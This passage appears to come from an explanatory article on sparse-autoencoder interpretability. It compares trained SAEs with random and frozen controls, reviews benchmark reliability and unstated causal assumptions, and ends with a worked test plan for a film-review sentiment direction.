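The frozen decoder came close to the trained SAE on probing but was far behind on editing. The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE on editing and nearly matched it on interpretability, but was well behind on probing with five latents. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. It is therefore too strong to say that the controls as a group match trained SAEs, but an SAE with random or partly random directions can get a respectable score on any one of these tests.

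The controls also involve a good deal of training. An SAE with a frozen decoder still learns its encoder, and one with a frozen encoder still learns its decoder and the thresholds at which latents become active. The editing test trains a mask that selects which latents to exchange. The random directions in the frozen decoder came from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so they too reflected the network to some extent.

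Latents in the soft-frozen decoder can still move considerably from their starting directions. If r is a latent's starting direction and t is any direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1, then 0.8r + 0.6t also has length 1 and stays within the limit of 0.8 cosine similarity with r. Its cosine similarity with t is 0.6, far more than a random direction would have. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a latent almost certainly cannot reach the exact direction of a given feature, but it may not need to in order to be useful. Their stricter test is more persuasive, because raising the limit to 0.95 reduces the largest possible similarity with t to about 0.31, yet the editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681.

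At layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, trained SAEs and controls all had editing scores between about 0.48 and 0.53. The score averages success at changing the right fact with success at leaving others alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The near-ties show only that the test didn't work at those layers.

### Where random controls fall behind

Other tests separate learned directions from random ones more clearly. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 completes with "Mary". They tested whether editing a few latents could have the same effect as replacing an activation with one from a prompt with different names. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs with frozen random decoders did much worse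 on this task than trained ones. The task may be harder with random directions because it limits the number of edits and specifies their exact effect.

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on a transformer that had learned to predict moves from 16 million human chess games and, as a control, on a copy with random weights. Because the rules of chess determine the position after every move, they could check the latents against the actual board. They used two metrics. Coverage measures how well single latents identify properties of the position. Board reconstruction measures how well latents that were at least 95% precise on one set of games predict the positions in other games.

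| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Best SAEs, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| SAEs, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The SAEs evidently found something the network had learned, though much less than was linearly readable. This result shows that the network's training mattered but leaves open whether the SAE's directions mattered, so it is consistent with the result from frozen dictionaries.

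Counting pieces on their starting squares would have made the reconstruction score misleading, because anyone can guess many of them without following the game. At the first layer, where probes found little information about the board, the score was 0.52 with those pieces included and 0.01 when the researchers excluded them.

How a trained SAE compares with a random dictionary can also depend on the score used, even within one application. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), which concerns predictions about clinical trials, more latent names passed verification for a trained SAE than for a random dictionary. But the trained SAE was only 1.8 percentage points more accurate at predicting whether a trial would be completed, with an uncertainty interval from −1.2 to 4.9.

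### Coherent patterns along random directions

Researchers usually decide what a direction means by looking at the texts with the highest readings along it, but random directions can also look meaningful when examined this way. Korznikov and colleagues used a frozen encoder in which a random vector determined which texts activated each latent, and about 30% of the latents still had interpretability scores above 0.7. At some layers of the image model CLIP, the pictures that activated trained latents formed clearer groups than the pictures that activated random ones, but at other layers the difference was hard to see.

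One likely reason that arbitrary directions can seem meaningful is that activations form clusters. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and in a collection of texts, recipes have activations near (3, 0), court rulings near (−1, 2) and weather reports near (−2, −2). Projections onto the arbitrary direction (0.6, 0.8) are about 1.8 for recipes, 1.0 for court rulings and −2.8 for weather reports. The texts with the highest projections are all recipes, so the direction seems to mean "recipe". In a collection without recipes, it would seem to mean "court ruling". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a related illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues described in 2021, in which individual neurons in BERT misleadingly appear to encode a concept.

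A researcher can guard against this by mixing top texts from random directions with those from the proposed feature and having people label them without knowing which is which. The mixture should also include texts with middling readings, because the recipe example looks convincing only when people see just the top texts.

### Scores that rank the right answer low

Null models show whether a score is high when it should be low. To check whether it is also high when it should be, researchers need a case with a known answer. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time, and trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 latents. They counted a feature as recovered if a latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When all features were equally common, one type of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered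 only 3 of the 3,200 features, while another type, TopK, recovered 99.9%. With more realistic frequencies, TopK recovered 43% and the other three types recovered 7% to 9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tests SAE benchmarks on artificial data with 16,384 known features, some of them arranged in hierarchies. Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents and added an oracle, a dictionary that has the true directions of the 4,096 most common features and gives their exact values. A sound measure of quality should rank the oracle first.

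The spurious correlation removal test trains a classifier on data where two properties always occur together, such as being a doctor and being male. It then removes the latents most associated with the unwanted property, ten in the standard version, and measures how much of the bias disappears. The oracle ranked below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on this test. In a correct dictionary, one latent may carry the whole property, so removing the other nine might only do damage, though this is a guess. When the test removed 500 latents, SAEs whose directions matched the true ones more closely tended to score lower (rank correlation −0.64).

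A second score, targeted probe perturbation, measures whether removing latents for one category harms that category's classifier and leaves others intact. The standard version had no correlation (−0.03) with the quality of the directions, but the correlation was 0.42 when the categories were features outside the dictionary, where there should have been no relationship. Shi and colleagues mention that SAEs trained on a random network have scored higher on this test than SAEs trained on the real one, partly because probes on the random network were less accurate to begin with. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both scores.

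Sparse probing did better, with a correlation of 0.70 when the probe used one latent. With the standard 16 latents, nearly every SAE scored above 99%, although the average similarity between their directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin also measured how much scores vary when only the evaluation's random seed changes. For an SAE at the layer of Gemma that Korznikov and colleagues studied, the scores from two single runs of one-latent probing had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The headline gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is smaller than that, but Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three seeds, which makes smaller gaps detectable.

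Chanin could not check automated interpretability or causal editing in this way, because artificial activations have no text to describe and no network to edit. As a result, nobody has used known features to show that these two scores track SAE quality.

### Unstated assumptions in causal claims

More than one explanation can beat every null model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simple example. Two neurons, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. Removing either neuron alone doesn't change the output, because the other still carries the input. Explanations that attribute the output to A alone, B alone or both all reproduce the network's outputs perfectly. To separate them, a researcher can set A to 1 when the input is 0. This makes the output 1, which the B-only explanation fails to predict. But in a large network, nobody knows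 in advance which interventions will separate the candidate explanations.

A causal conclusion therefore depends on assumptions, such as that no second pathway produces the same effect. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) checked whether researchers state these assumptions in ten selected papers on circuits, SAEs, probing and related methods, including those by Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues. None had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. Six discussed them in part, and four did not discuss them at all. No paper tested whether its assumptions could be false, though three examined how sensitive the results were. Five treated a success measure, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three more did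 so in part.

A larger sample of 30 papers gave similar results. None had a section on assumptions, and between 19 and 26 substituted a success measure, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements. But the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. An abstract can't contain a separate section, so the count of zero was almost guaranteed. The coders also agreed only 57% of the time on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions. The evidence therefore comes mostly from the ten papers, which Lin and Liu chose by hand and one person coded. Those papers show that prominent work omits these assumptions, but not how common the omission is.

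Lin and Liu want papers that make causal claims to list their assumptions, test or stress at least one, and explain what would change if that assumption failed. For a claim that steering an SAE latent reveals a feature, one assumption would be that the latent is a unit of the network. Successful steering does not test this, since steering a mixture of several features could have the same effect.

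### A test plan for one claim

Suppose a researcher wants to claim that a chat model represents whether a film review is favourable. A testable version of this claim might have three parts: layer 16 represents this along one direction at the full stop of a one-sentence review, training produced the representation, and the model uses it when asked whether the reviewer would recommend the film.

The test sentences have to rule out simpler explanations. The researcher writes reviews in four forms:

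- "The acting was good, not dull." (favourable)
- "The acting was not dull but good." (favourable)
- "The acting was dull, not good." (unfavourable)
- "The acting was not good but dull." (unfavourable)

Favourable and unfavourable reviews contain the same words, so word identity is not a confound. The last adjective determines whether a review is favourable only when combined with the sentence pattern. Hänni and colleagues showed that random layers can make such combinations readable, so the plan needs a random network as a control.

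The researcher computes the direction as a difference of means on 1,000 sentences and tests it on 1,000 others with different nouns and adjectives. The researcher also uses the first set to find a layer where replacing the whole activation with the one from the opposite review switches the model's answer at least 80% of the time. Without this check, a later failure might only mean that the model uses information about the review from other tokens.

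| | Representation | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The direction separates favourable from unfavourable reviews | Swapping the component along the direction with that of the opposite review switches the model's answer |
| Null model | 20 copies of the network with random layers and the original token embeddings, each with its own direction | 100 random directions with the covariance of real activations, and changes of the same size |
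| Threshold | At least 90% correct, and at least 10 points above the best copy | At least 60% of answers switch, more than for any random direction, and at least 95% of answers about which aspect of the film the review discusses stay the same |
| Result against the claim | Below 90%, the layer does not represent the property at this tolerance; if a copy comes within 10 points, the evidence doesn't support a role for training | Fewer switches, an equal effect from a random direction, or more changes to the unrelated answers |

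Suppose the direction classifies 96% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 71% for the best random copy. The swap changes 24% of the answers, while no random direction changes more than 3%. The claim about representation passes, but the claim about use fails because the researcher had predicted 60%, even though the effect is far beyond chance (p = 1/101, or about 0.01). The model may still rely on the direction a little, or mainly on a second representation of the same property, but either would be a new claim that needs new test sentences.
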